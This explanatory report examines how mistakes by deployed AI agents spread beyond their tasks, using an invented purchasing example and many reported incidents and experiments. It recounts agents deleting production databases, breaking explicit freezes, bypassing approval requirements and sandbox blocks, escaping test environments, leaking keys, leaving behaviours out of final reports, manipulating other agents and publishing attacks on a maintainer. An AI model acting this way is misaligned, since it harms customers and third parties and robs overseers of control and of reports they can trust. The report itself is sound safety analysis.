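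Integrity checks are good at detecting damaged records, but as Wang and colleagues explain, they don't detect an intact record that is wrong. Such a record may once have been correct. In an example from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent updates a customer's shipping address while another continues to retrieve the old one.

A record marked as outdated may still do damage. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems that store facts for agents to look up later. Each system held company policies that no longer applied, such as one letting a single operator transfer up to $1 million, along with the policies that replaced them. Two systems returned both the old and new policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. They also returned a label marking the old policy as invalid, but the agents received only the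 policy text, as is standard in such applications. Agents took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. One of the two systems, mem0, behaved this way only after the researchers changed a default setting, so the result counts less against mem0 as people normally use it.

How far a false record spreads depends on who reads it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a coordinating agent that assigns work to several others. One worker's mistake can stay local if the coordinator checks the results against independent evidence. But if the coordinator sends every worker the same false premise, they will all be wrong in the same way, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

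These errors are also easy to miss. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) studied bug reports about agents and found 20 in which the model had fabricated a statement, such as search results it had never retrieved. In 18 of them, the software showed no sign of a fault.

### A commitment to an outsider

A supplier that receives a wrong order starts to fill it, whereas a wrong entry inside a firm may sit unnoticed until somebody corrects it. The supplier reserves stock, books a lorry and sends an invoice, and the buyer then has to receive, store and pay for the goods. If the agent handles those tasks too, one mistaken order leads to several further actions, some of which may be new commitments to other firms. An error spreads this way only if the agent can bind its principal, or the other party believes it can, and nobody reviews the deal before the agent accepts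 it.

Unlike the other mechanisms, this one can do harm even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Renting a warehouse is a sensible response to a large delivery, so someone who reviewed only the lease would see a good reason to sign it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that any irreversible action taken early limits the corrections available later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. They cite simulated tests from 2024 in which agents made binding commitments without authority, although the users meant no harm and had only left out details. They propose that an agent pause before any step that creates a commitment its user has not clearly approved, state the consequences, and ask the user whether to proceed.

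### Retries that use up what others need

When an action fails, or seems to, and the agent repeats it, every attempt uses some money, part of a service's request quota, or some of a server's capacity. If other people and programs draw on the same supply and the agent's share has no cap, the repeated attempts leave less for them.

A retry does the most harm when the original action succeeded. OUCH's reference numbers guard against this, but Wang and colleagues explain that this kind of protection can fail with agents. A conventional program resends the same request, whereas a language model writes it again, perhaps with different wording or details, so a duplicate check based on the original may not recognise it. They also note that if an operator restores an agent to an earlier saved state, the agent can repeat payments it already made.

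Agents often retry. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, the command-line agents sent two or more changes to the same address on the platform in 61.8% of tasks, and the platforms refused 31% of their attempted changes. But harmful duplicates were rare. In 200 tasks that each asked for a single new record, these agents created a second one only twice. The paper's automatic check marked one of those two runs as a success because it checked only that a matching record existed, not how many there were.

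Jha and colleagues found that agents took two to three times as many steps after running into an error as they did on the same task without one. The extra steps add to the computing bill even if each one is harmless. An agent can also exhaust shared capacity in a single step. Futurism relays a network engineer's account of agents that tried to fix a slow connection by restarting a server that three other services depended on.

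### Boxes and cases: an invented example

In this invented example, a manager tells the packaging agent to buy 1,000 boxes at $4 each. The supplier has just changed its online catalogue and now sells the same boxes only in cases of ten, at $40 a case. The agent enters 1,000 as the quantity, so it orders 10,000 boxes for $40,000 instead of 1,000 for $4,000. The supplier will bill the firm in four instalments of $10,000.

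The supplier confirms a delivery that will not fit in the stockroom, so the agent finds a storage company and signs a 12-month lease at $1,500 a month, or $18,000 in total. The firm's budget system rejects the lease payments because the order has used up most of the department's money. The agent resubmits the request several times, and it is rejected each time. The agent then looks for savings. Its account with the electronic signing service covers all the firm's contracts, so it finds and cancels a maintenance contract for another department's machines. The budget system then approves the lease.

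The agent now has far more boxes than it needs, so it tries to stop the stock-control software from buying more. The software places an order whenever stock falls below a reorder level. The firm gave the agent access to this code so that it could adjust the settings for packaging, but the packaging shares its reorder level with 300 other products. The agent lowers the level. Over the following weeks, the software reorders all 300 products too late, and some run out.

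| Step | Mechanism | New spending | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 1,000 cases | The original error, which becomes a commitment | $40,000 | The purchasing department |
| Rents storage | Duties created by the commitment | $18,000 | The purchasing department |
| Resubmits the refused request | Retries | None | Possibly other users of the budget system |
| Cancels the maintenance contract | A different kind of action after an obstacle, made possible by a wide credential | None | A department with no part in the purchase |
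| Lowers the reorder level | A wide credential, then a false record | None | Everyone who relies on the 300 products |

The new spending comes to $58,000, of which the manager wanted $4,000. That total doesn't include the last two steps, because cancelling the contract saves money and buying less of 300 products also saves money at first. Someone who watched only the firm's spending would think the agent was getting its costs under control just as it started to harm other departments.

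The retries do little damage in this version because the budget system rejects every request. If it had accepted the first one and then failed to send a reply, the agent might have paid for the storage twice.

The code change also fits the formal definition of a confused deputy. The agent's credential gives it authority over the stock levels of 300 other products, which the manager who asked for boxes does not have. As in Hardy's case, the mistake is partly due to a permission that somebody granted earlier for a good reason.

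### The last cheap place to stop

To stop the order before the agent submitted it, the manager would only have had to say whether 1,000 meant boxes or cases. Once the supplier accepted the order, the cost of cancelling depended on the supplier's terms and on whether the lorry had left.

The agent also had a warning at that point, since its instructions gave a price of $4 and the page showed $40. Wang and colleagues looked for missed warnings of this kind in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In the median run, the original mistake occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the mistake and its visible result was 67% of the run. A check at the end would usually have come long after the point when the mistake was easy to fix.

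These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often agents notice a contradiction and correct themselves. Most of the tasks involved answering research questions, and a language model did the annotation. Many agents would probably notice a tenfold difference in price, but the study shows that an agent can fail to correct an error even with a warning in plain view.

Stopping later would still have helped. If the manager had stepped in after the order but before the lease, the firm would have saved $18,000, kept the maintenance contract and avoided the trouble with the 300 products. Even just before the code change, one question to the engineers who maintain the stock-control software would have prevented the effects on other products. But each of these later stops requires somebody to connect a lease, a cancelled contract or a line of code with a box order, whereas before the order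 the manager only needed to check one number.

### The same mistake in a trading algorithm

Suppose a trading algorithm is told to buy 1,000 shares at $4, and a data supplier switches from counting single shares to lots of ten. The algorithm buys 10,000 shares for $40,000. The error is the same size. If the shares trade near $4, the order would pass all five of the invented broker's checks in the previous section. It is just within the limit of 10,000 shares, and the customer's exposure at that exchange would rise from $130,000 to $170,000, below the threshold of $200,000.

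This mistake stays contained mainly because the algorithm has a narrow action space, not because of the pre-trade controls. The firm now owns 9,000 shares it did not want, but they need no warehouse, and it can sell them through the same connection, probably within minutes if the stock trades actively. If the price has dropped by five cents by then, the firm loses $450 plus fees. The algorithm cannot respond to the surplus by renting space, cancelling a service contract or editing another program, because OUCH has no message for any of these.

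A trading loss can still affect the rest of a firm by draining its money, as it did at Knight Capital, but a $40,000 error is unlikely to do that to a broker. The packaging agent's error also affected the maintenance contract through a tight budget, but there the agent itself decided whose spending to cut.

### Ordinary software passes errors on too

One could object that none of this is specific to agents. Hardy's deputy was a compiler. Businesses have linked their programs for decades, and a wrong entry in one could always cause trouble in the next. A purchasing program linked directly to the supplier's catalogue might well have ordered 1,000 cases too.

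*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the objection. Its test environment, built on ServiceNow, has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows, all of them conventional software. In the paper's worked example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment takes the employee past three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's clearance by one level. A second workflow then removes any equipment that requires the old level. The agent sees only messages that its assignments succeeded. People wrote both workflows, and a human clerk who made the same two entries would have set off the same chain. When agents were shown a log of every database change, their success rate on some tasks rose by as much as seven times, so part of the problem is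 that business software doesn't show users its side effects.

The objection is right about false records. They spread through existing links, and it makes little difference whether an agent or an employee typed the wrong number. Retries are also an old problem, although agents make the standard protection less reliable.

A conventional integration carries errors only along links that somebody built. A developer may have connected the catalogue to purchasing, and purchasing to accounts. If the catalogue's unit changed, 10,000 boxes would arrive at a full stockroom and somebody there would phone the manager. The error could not reach the maintenance contract for another department's machines, because nobody had a reason to connect that contract to a box catalogue. The agent made the connection itself that day because it needed money.

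*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, similarly describes a change from software agents with predefined sets of actions to agents that can find tools and combine them across organisations. An agent with credentials for five systems could carry a mistake from any one of them to any of the other four, which makes 20 possible routes, though many would never be useful for any task. Engineers can list the links they have built between systems, test them and put a check on each, but an agent's route has no code to review before the agent takes it.

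The same flexibility can stop an error. A fixed integration would order 1,000 cases every time because it can't interpret the words "case of ten". An agent can read them and divide by ten, or ask the manager. Replacing an integration with an agent could therefore reduce wrong orders but make the remaining ones harder to contain.

Some evidence also suggests that agents rarely make unrequested changes during simple work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* checked tasks that only asked for information, so any change to the platform would be unrequested. Command-line agents attempted a change on 9 of 465 such tasks, and agents with a fixed catalogue of tools did so on 2 of 466. In the clearest case, the task was to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead. However, each task involved a single platform, so the agents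 had no second business system to change.

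## What has happened when deployed agents' errors left the task they were given?

Agents have deleted customer data, run up large bills and cancelled a stranger's booking while doing routine jobs. Most of these errors went beyond the task, but few crossed from one domain into another. The public accounts vary a lot in quality, since some come from the people involved and others from companies that sell protection against such incidents.

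### PocketOS: a routine task and a live database

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, and the backups stored beside it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Railway API*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

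According to Crane's statement, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system where engineers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses. Crane says that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete live storage, and that Railway gave no warning when it issued the token.

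The agent then sent a single command. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deletion took roughly nine seconds, so nobody had a realistic chance to step in.

Two controls might have prevented the loss. The agent had explicit rules against destructive actions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, but nothing outside the model enforced them. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours, which gave customers time to change their minds, but only when they used its website. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway admitting that the same deletion through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once.

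Railway's API documentation warned that the command permanently deletes a volume. A Railway employee quotes the warning in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread started by a customer who had lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did. An agent that checked the documentation before running the command would have seen the warning.

Accounts of the recovery differ. Crane wrote that Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of hearing about the loss, and Cooper confirmed this to ABC News, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). A month later, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reported that recovery took more than two days, relied partly on a three-month-old backup, and left some data permanently lost. Crane and Cooper are the better sources because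 both were directly involved, and they agree even though Crane had publicly blamed Railway.

But the 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane got in touch, and Crane's own timeline covers 30 hours. Particle.news reports that rental firms meanwhile had to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway could restore the data because it kept separate disaster backups. Publicity may also have helped PocketOS. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had accidentally wiped a database was told that Railway could do nothing without backups the customer had set up. The customer then cited Railway's post about PocketOS, which mentioned the disaster backups, and asked for an engineer.

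Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. This helps with future mistaken deletions but doesn't narrow the token's broad access. Other customers raised the token problem in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* One called the reach of such tokens "pretty dangerous".

### One null value and 15,000 paid calls

In the incident closest to agent commerce, an AI agent at an unnamed global financial-services provider ran up a $50,000 cloud bill. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes the incident. Pogorelec (2026) covers it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

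The firm had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and write in its internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a field that should have held data or been properly empty. The tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking someone, and each attempt involved more calls to a paid service. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions.

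These figures work out to an average of about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. At that rate, a $1,000 spending cap would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, in little more than a minute. Churchill argues that the firm lacked this kind of limit, which blocks the next call, and that a billing dashboard would only have shown the money after it was spent. Knight Capital's router also lacked a limit of this kind.

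The disrupted transactions are more relevant to cross-domain failure, because they affected business unrelated to the broken record. Churchill blames the agent's write access, but he doesn't say whether the agent wrote bad values into the databases or just overloaded them. He also doesn't say who stopped the agent or how the firm repaired the damage.

### Technicians sent out by mistake

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also include the case of an Australian telecoms company whose bot kept sending out technicians by mistake. The original account, AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), comes from someone who says they saw the project up close. It describes a system very unlike a general agent.

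The company introduced the bot in early 2018 to handle every network fault that customers reported. The bot ran a series of checks and then took one of three preset actions: fixing the fault remotely, sending a technician, or passing the case to a human operator. It sent technicians to many faults that only a human could make sense of. Visits were the most expensive way to fix a fault, and the company had meant them as a last resort.

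Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify this case as a failed attempt to stop an agent. In the original account, the obstacle was mostly staffing. The company had put the bot between customers and operators, so either every fault went through the bot or none did, and the company had already let go of the people who would have handled faults by hand. It kept the bot running while trying to repair it in a second project that lasted more than a year. The loss was allegedly about $11 million.

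That is the largest loss among the deployed agents described here, although the bot had only three possible actions and never did anything outside its job. As at Knight, a narrow action space did not keep the loss small. But the figure comes from one person's memory of an unnamed company, and the same article gives conflicting impressions of how quickly anyone noticed the problem.

### A place on a gym waitlist

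The smallest loss was one person's place in an exercise class. In a story quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Genie in the Wild*, an Australian named Andrew asked OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to book gym classes for him. Within minutes it found a way to book several weeks ahead, much earlier than the gym meant to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

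The agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by removing the person who was first in line, and its message ended, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already" (Willison, 2026). Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that when Andrew asked the agent to put the other member back, it couldn't. Andrew learned about the cancellation after it had happened. Only a permission check in the gym's software could have stopped it, and the software had none.

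Summaries of the case differ on the agent's aim. AI Incident Database's *Gym members*, which dates the incident to April 30, 2026, says the agent made the removal while testing what the system allowed. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), a machine-written entry, says the agent cancelled the reservation to move Andrew up. The agent's message supports both readings. Andrew had only asked whether a move was possible, so the agent may have treated his question as permission to try one.

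The AI Incident Database's main entry on the case, *Incident 1642*, emphasises the flaws in the gym provider's software. A dishonest member with some technical skill could also have used them. Andrew benefited from them, though he does not seem to have been looking for them.

### Other purchases, transfers and outages

A journalist asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen with his card for about $31 through the delivery service Instacart. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list. No attacker was involved, and the instruction was only slightly ambiguous.

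Halamish and Tokarev describe a GitHub complaint from a user who had told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to close one cryptocurrency position. According to the complaint, the agent also moved nearly the whole balance of the user's ordinary wallet, about 1,446 USDT (a token meant to be worth a dollar), to a wallet for trading futures. Both wallets were at the same exchange, so the money had not gone to anyone else, but the user had not agreed to the transfer.

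Over three weeks, a Claude agent running an office vending business let customers talk it into lower prices and free goods. It eventually set prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke. An AI customer support agent at Cursor, signing itself "Sam", explained a login bug by citing a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

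Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a larger software failure in December 2025 after it gave its coding agent Kiro a bug to fix. Kiro inherited the elevated access of the engineer who assigned the work, which let it bypass AWS's usual requirement that two people approve a production change. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Halamish and Tokarev say the affected systems were for analysing cloud costs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues count this as at least the second such disruption in a few months, but AWS tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

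In the clearest case of an agent switching to a different type of action, a coding agent built on OpenClaw went from contributing code, which was its task, to attacking someone's reputation. After a project's volunteer maintainer rejected its code change because an AI had written it, the agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

### Tests that reached real outsiders

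Developers and governments also run agents in tests meant to contain them, and some of these agents have affected people outside the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken out of a closed environment and reached the open internet without human direction. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and an internal research prototype.

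The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that month. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left the agent connected to the internet and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. It reports no resulting harm.

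*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports a wider set of cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

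One of these agents had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators treated it as spam, so it had little effect. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A firm that gives an agent a company card probably watches it less closely than Anthropic watches its tests.

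These cases show that an agent can act outside its task even when someone has set up restrictions to prevent it. They don't show how often an ordinary purchasing agent would do the same, since testers choose hard situations and sometimes remove protections on purpose.

### Mistakes and knowing breaches

An agent can exceed its task because it misunderstands something or because it disobeys an instruction it can see. The accounting agent is the clearest example of a mistake, since nobody had told it when to stop. The egg purchase also looks like a misreading. In the gym case, no reported instruction told the agent to leave other members alone, though most people would have known to do so without being told.

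In the clearest breach of instructions, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order several times. The agent afterwards described its action as taken "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

The PocketOS incident was probably both a mistake and a rule violation, because the agent guessed instead of checking and broke its rules against destructive actions. Its later admission, "I violated every principle I was given", attracted a lot of attention but is weak evidence about what happened inside the model, since language models readily apologize when asked to account for a disaster. The written rules are better evidence, because anyone with the logs can check whether the agent had them before it acted.

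The UK institute's follow-up work gives stronger evidence that misunderstanding does not explain all of this behaviour. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not fully carry over to real work.

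A clearer instruction might have saved the journalist $31, but the founder using Replit had already given a clear instruction more than once. A limit enforced outside the model would have prevented both errors.

### How many cases crossed domains?

The table below sorts nine of the deployed agents by whether their errors did harm in another domain and, if so, whether the agent carried the error there itself or existing links between systems did:

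| Case | Kind of work | Mistake or breach | Harm in another domain? | Did the agent carry it there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Software | Both | Yes, rental firms' bookings | No, the firms relied on the database |
| Accounting agent | Commerce | Mistake | Probably, live transactions | Possibly, through its write access |
| Telecoms bot | Field service | Design flaw | No | No |
| Gym waitlist | Commerce | Unclear | No, same booking system | No |
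| Egg purchase | Commerce | Mistake | No | No |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Commerce | Probably a mistake | No, same exchange | No |
| Amazon's Kiro | Software | Unclear | None reported | No |
| Replit | Software | Breach | None reported | No |
| OpenClaw post | Software | Not a slip; no reported rule against it | Yes, a volunteer's reputation | Yes |

By this count, three of the nine cases crossed domains, including the accounting case, which is uncertain. The agent itself clearly carried the problem into another domain only in the case of the OpenClaw post, where the problem was a response to a refusal rather than an error that spread. Someone could reasonably divide the domains differently. If staging and production counted as separate domains, PocketOS would become a case where the agent itself crossed domains. But the two share an owner and a host, and the agent used only one kind of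 access.

Each mechanism in the invented example of the boxes has happened on its own somewhere. The PocketOS agent used a credential made for another purpose, and the accounting agent retried without limit. None of the nine cases resembles the example as a whole, and the full chain through several kinds of business action is still a prediction.

Apart from the accounting agent, the commercial cases are also milder than the software ones, with stakes as small as eggs and a place on a waitlist. This may be because people have mostly used agents for programming so far, as Stein's tool counts suggest, or because card payments and retail orders already have decent limits. These incidents aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

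### What incident collections leave out

Nine stories are too few for reliable statistics, and the larger collections do not solve the problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues narrowed 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, to 695 incidents. They coded 242 of these as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead and the user mostly delegated, approved or observed. The other 453 involved systems such as chatbots and image generators, where the user took part at each step.

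In 261 of the 695 incidents (38%), the system went beyond what its user thought they had delegated, and 91 of those involved high autonomy. The 38% can't be used to estimate how many agents fail this way, or what share of all agent failures are of this kind, because the repositories contain only failures that somebody noticed and made public. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about frequency, and they expect severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news to be overrepresented.

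They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 relevant incidents, so the 695 may be only three-quarters of those in the two repositories. The repositories also overlap little. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, one repository had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If each repository had collected its cases independently, this overlap would suggest that there were about 53 such incidents, of which the two together contained 30. The true number is probably higher, since both repositories draw on the same famous news stories.

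A bigger gap is the missing count of uneventful runs. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases of what they call agent-inflicted damage from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. They connect the increase to wide adoption of coding agents. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from the counts whether agents became more dangerous. If firms gave agents ten times as many tasks and failures rose fivefold, each task would be half as risky as before.

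Their collection has other problems. They began with 7,246 records, prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases, 188 of them with no outside attacker, but their three main categories add up to 218. They also list three incidents with bills of exactly $47,000 each, which could have happened at three different firms or could be one story that three sources retold with different details.

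Halamish and Tokarev published their findings through Cyera, a security company that launched a product for controlling agents that summer. Mandiant sells security services too. Churchill's firm runs its own agents and uses the accounting case to explain its methods. These commercial interests don't make the incidents false, and security firms see failures that their clients would never publish. But a vendor has little reason to collect cases where an ordinary control worked, and those cases would show which controls are worth having.

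Both repositories also omit how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had to reconstruct what they could from news reports. In 60 of their incidents, somebody could see the problem but had no meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved agents with high autonomy. The nine-second PocketOS incident fits this pattern. However, most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the difference could partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

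The collections hold very little on commerce. Halamish and Tokarev classify 137 incidents as real-world damage, of which 65 are deletions and only 19 are financial harm. Their financial examples are mostly runaway computing bills and trading losses, and none involves a bad supply contract. For example, a coding agent spent $4,200 in three hours of retries, and a trading agent lost 62% of its capital in 17 days.

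Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that none of their 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, as buyers' and sellers' agents normally do. Negotiations between such agents may still be rare. They may also go wrong without leaving a record of the error, since an invoice for overpriced packaging looks like any other.

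## What do experiments show about agents that meet an obstacle?

Incident collections leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. An experimenter can record every run, block an agent on purpose, and compare the result with the same task without the obstacle. Jha and colleagues did this in *Agent Meltdowns* (May 2026), the study in which an agent emailed a stranger about a missing data file.

### Seven ordinary errors

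The researchers ran each agent in a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. Inside it they could make a file disappear, or intercept a request to a website and return an error page. They wrote seven small tasks, such as summarising a local file or analysing data at a web address, and paired each with one error. Each task also had a version without the error. Nobody tried to attack or mislead the agents.

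GPT-5 ran in Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and the HAL Generalist Agent, four agent frameworks, which give a model its tools and return the results. Five other OpenAI models, as well as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, each ran in one or two of these frameworks. A pilot of 80 runs tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

Jha and colleagues define an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, with no attacker involved. They list 13 such behaviours, including reading unrelated files, evading a website's limits, contacting third parties and making false claims about the result. A language model labelled the runs and graded each behaviour as low, medium or high in severity. A run counted as a meltdown if it had at least one behaviour graded medium or high.

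By this measure, 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with errors (65%) were meltdowns. Among 406 successful runs without errors, only one had a medium-severity behaviour and none had a high-severity one. This contrast is good evidence that the errors triggered the behaviour. Some of the labels may be wrong, since a second language model reviewed 150 of the meltdowns and agreed with only 82% of the labels. But even if 18% of all the meltdowns were mislabelled, more than half of the runs with errors would still be meltdowns.

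| Simulated error | Runs | Share with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| Local file needs administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| Local file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read a local file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web page is missing | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page loads without the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| Program lacks a component it needs | 180 | 10.6% |

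The table leaves out the Claude pilot, in which 53 of 80 runs were meltdowns. The rate in the table's last row is probably so low because the user had asked whether a program ran successfully, so "No, it failed" was a complete answer. A partly loaded page also gave the agent something to give the user. In the other five cases, an agent that stopped had little to give the user.

### Which meltdowns reached another system?

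Many of these behaviours stay within the task. With GPT-5 in Codex, 80 of the 120 runs with a missing web page contained a false or unsupported claim, a category that includes stating without proof that a file doesn't exist. Telling the user exactly how to loosen a file's permissions could also count as a meltdown, though some users would find it helpful. The 65% therefore doesn't measure how often agents cause serious harm or make errors that spread.

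Contacting an outsider is the clearest change of action type, because every task was only to read, run or analyse something. In the 912 GPT-5 runs with an error, Jha and colleagues counted 192 cases of unauthorised outreach, about one for every five runs. Some of these agents only drafted a message or collected an address. The email tool only simulated sending, and the researchers later checked the network traffic and found no unauthorised contact with real third parties.

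But one trial run, before the main experiment, had consequences outside the container. An agent running GPT-5.2 looked for a text file on a researcher's website and got a "page not found" error. It tried variations of the address, searched the web, found the researcher's GitHub account, and downloaded and read every text file there. One file held a well-known AI safety test, which included requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

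In this case a missing page led to a blocked account and then a security inquiry, although the agent only searched, downloaded and read. An error can therefore cross domains even when the agent's type of action does not change. A rule that stopped the agent from sending emails or changing files would not have prevented this error.

In the Claude pilot, an agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It discovered that its container was blocking one website, recorded this in its memory and stopped. Goal mode, a setting that keeps an agent working until it reaches the user's goal, prompted it to continue. The agent then bypassed the block, reached Google's real servers, and saved working instructions for the bypass in memory that later agents could read. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

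In another run, an agent couldn't read a protected file, so it printed the computer's environment settings. These included the value it wanted, but also the researchers' key for OpenAI's services, which had nothing to do with the file. In their final reports, the agents did not mention 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours that they had successfully carried out.

### More capable models found more ways round

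Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common as OpenAI's models improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. The five were searching the local machine, searching the web for other copies, reading files outside the task, evading limits on websites, and weakening the security of a connection. Coding skill and inventiveness help with all of these, as they do with legitimate problem-solving.

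The other eight behaviours didn't rise steadily. Jha and colleagues present the trend as tentative because it comes from a single company's models and they had only 84 runs with errors for most pairings of model and framework. Giving GPT-5 more reasoning time didn't reduce meltdowns. Goal mode seemed to make them worse in the Claude pilot, with 52 medium- or high-severity behaviours compared with 39 without it.

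They also calculated what a cap on the number of steps would have done. A cap of ten, the typical maximum in the survey of practitioners that Stein cites, would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 11% of the successful error-free runs. Because many meltdowns start early, a cap of three would have prevented 70% of them, but it would also have cut short half of the successful runs.

### Two weeks with email, chat and a command line

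Those agents each worked alone on a short task. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let people interact for two weeks with six agents running on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the gym case. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own cloud machine with storage and an unrestricted command line, an email account, and access to the chat service Discord.

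The organisers encouraged the twenty AI researchers who took part to try to break the agents. They deliberately let untrusted people talk directly to the agents, which OpenClaw's developers advise against. The cases show what can happen under pressure, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often it happens.

In the case closest to an ordinary obstacle, a tester asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the tester kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting its whole email setup. The tester approved this twice, so Ash wiped the mail software on its machine and reported that the secret was gone. Nobody had asked Ash's owner, who found the email still on the provider's server and had to reinstall the software. The next day Ash described the episode in a public post on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

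In other cases, agents caused harm because a safeguard that worked in one channel failed in another. When a tester copied the owner's display name in an existing Discord channel, the agent Ash noticed that the account number was wrong. The tester tried again in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt, and got it to delete its memory files and reassign administrative access.

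Another tester persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", an online document that the tester could still edit. After the tester added a list of banned members, Ash removed real people from the Discord server. It also tried to make another agent shut down by sending it manipulative emails, and shared the document with a third agent without being told to. In a later test, a tester posing as the owner invented an emergency involving a named person, and Ash emailed the accusation to its entire contact list.

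The agents also resisted manipulation in several tests. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, however the tester framed the request. Another agent rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands and hidden instructions. An agent named Jarvis had disclosed private emails, including a bank account number, but refused to alter them. Because it shared storage with the mail server, it might have been able to edit the records directly, but it kept to the mail interface even when a tester argued at length for direct edits.

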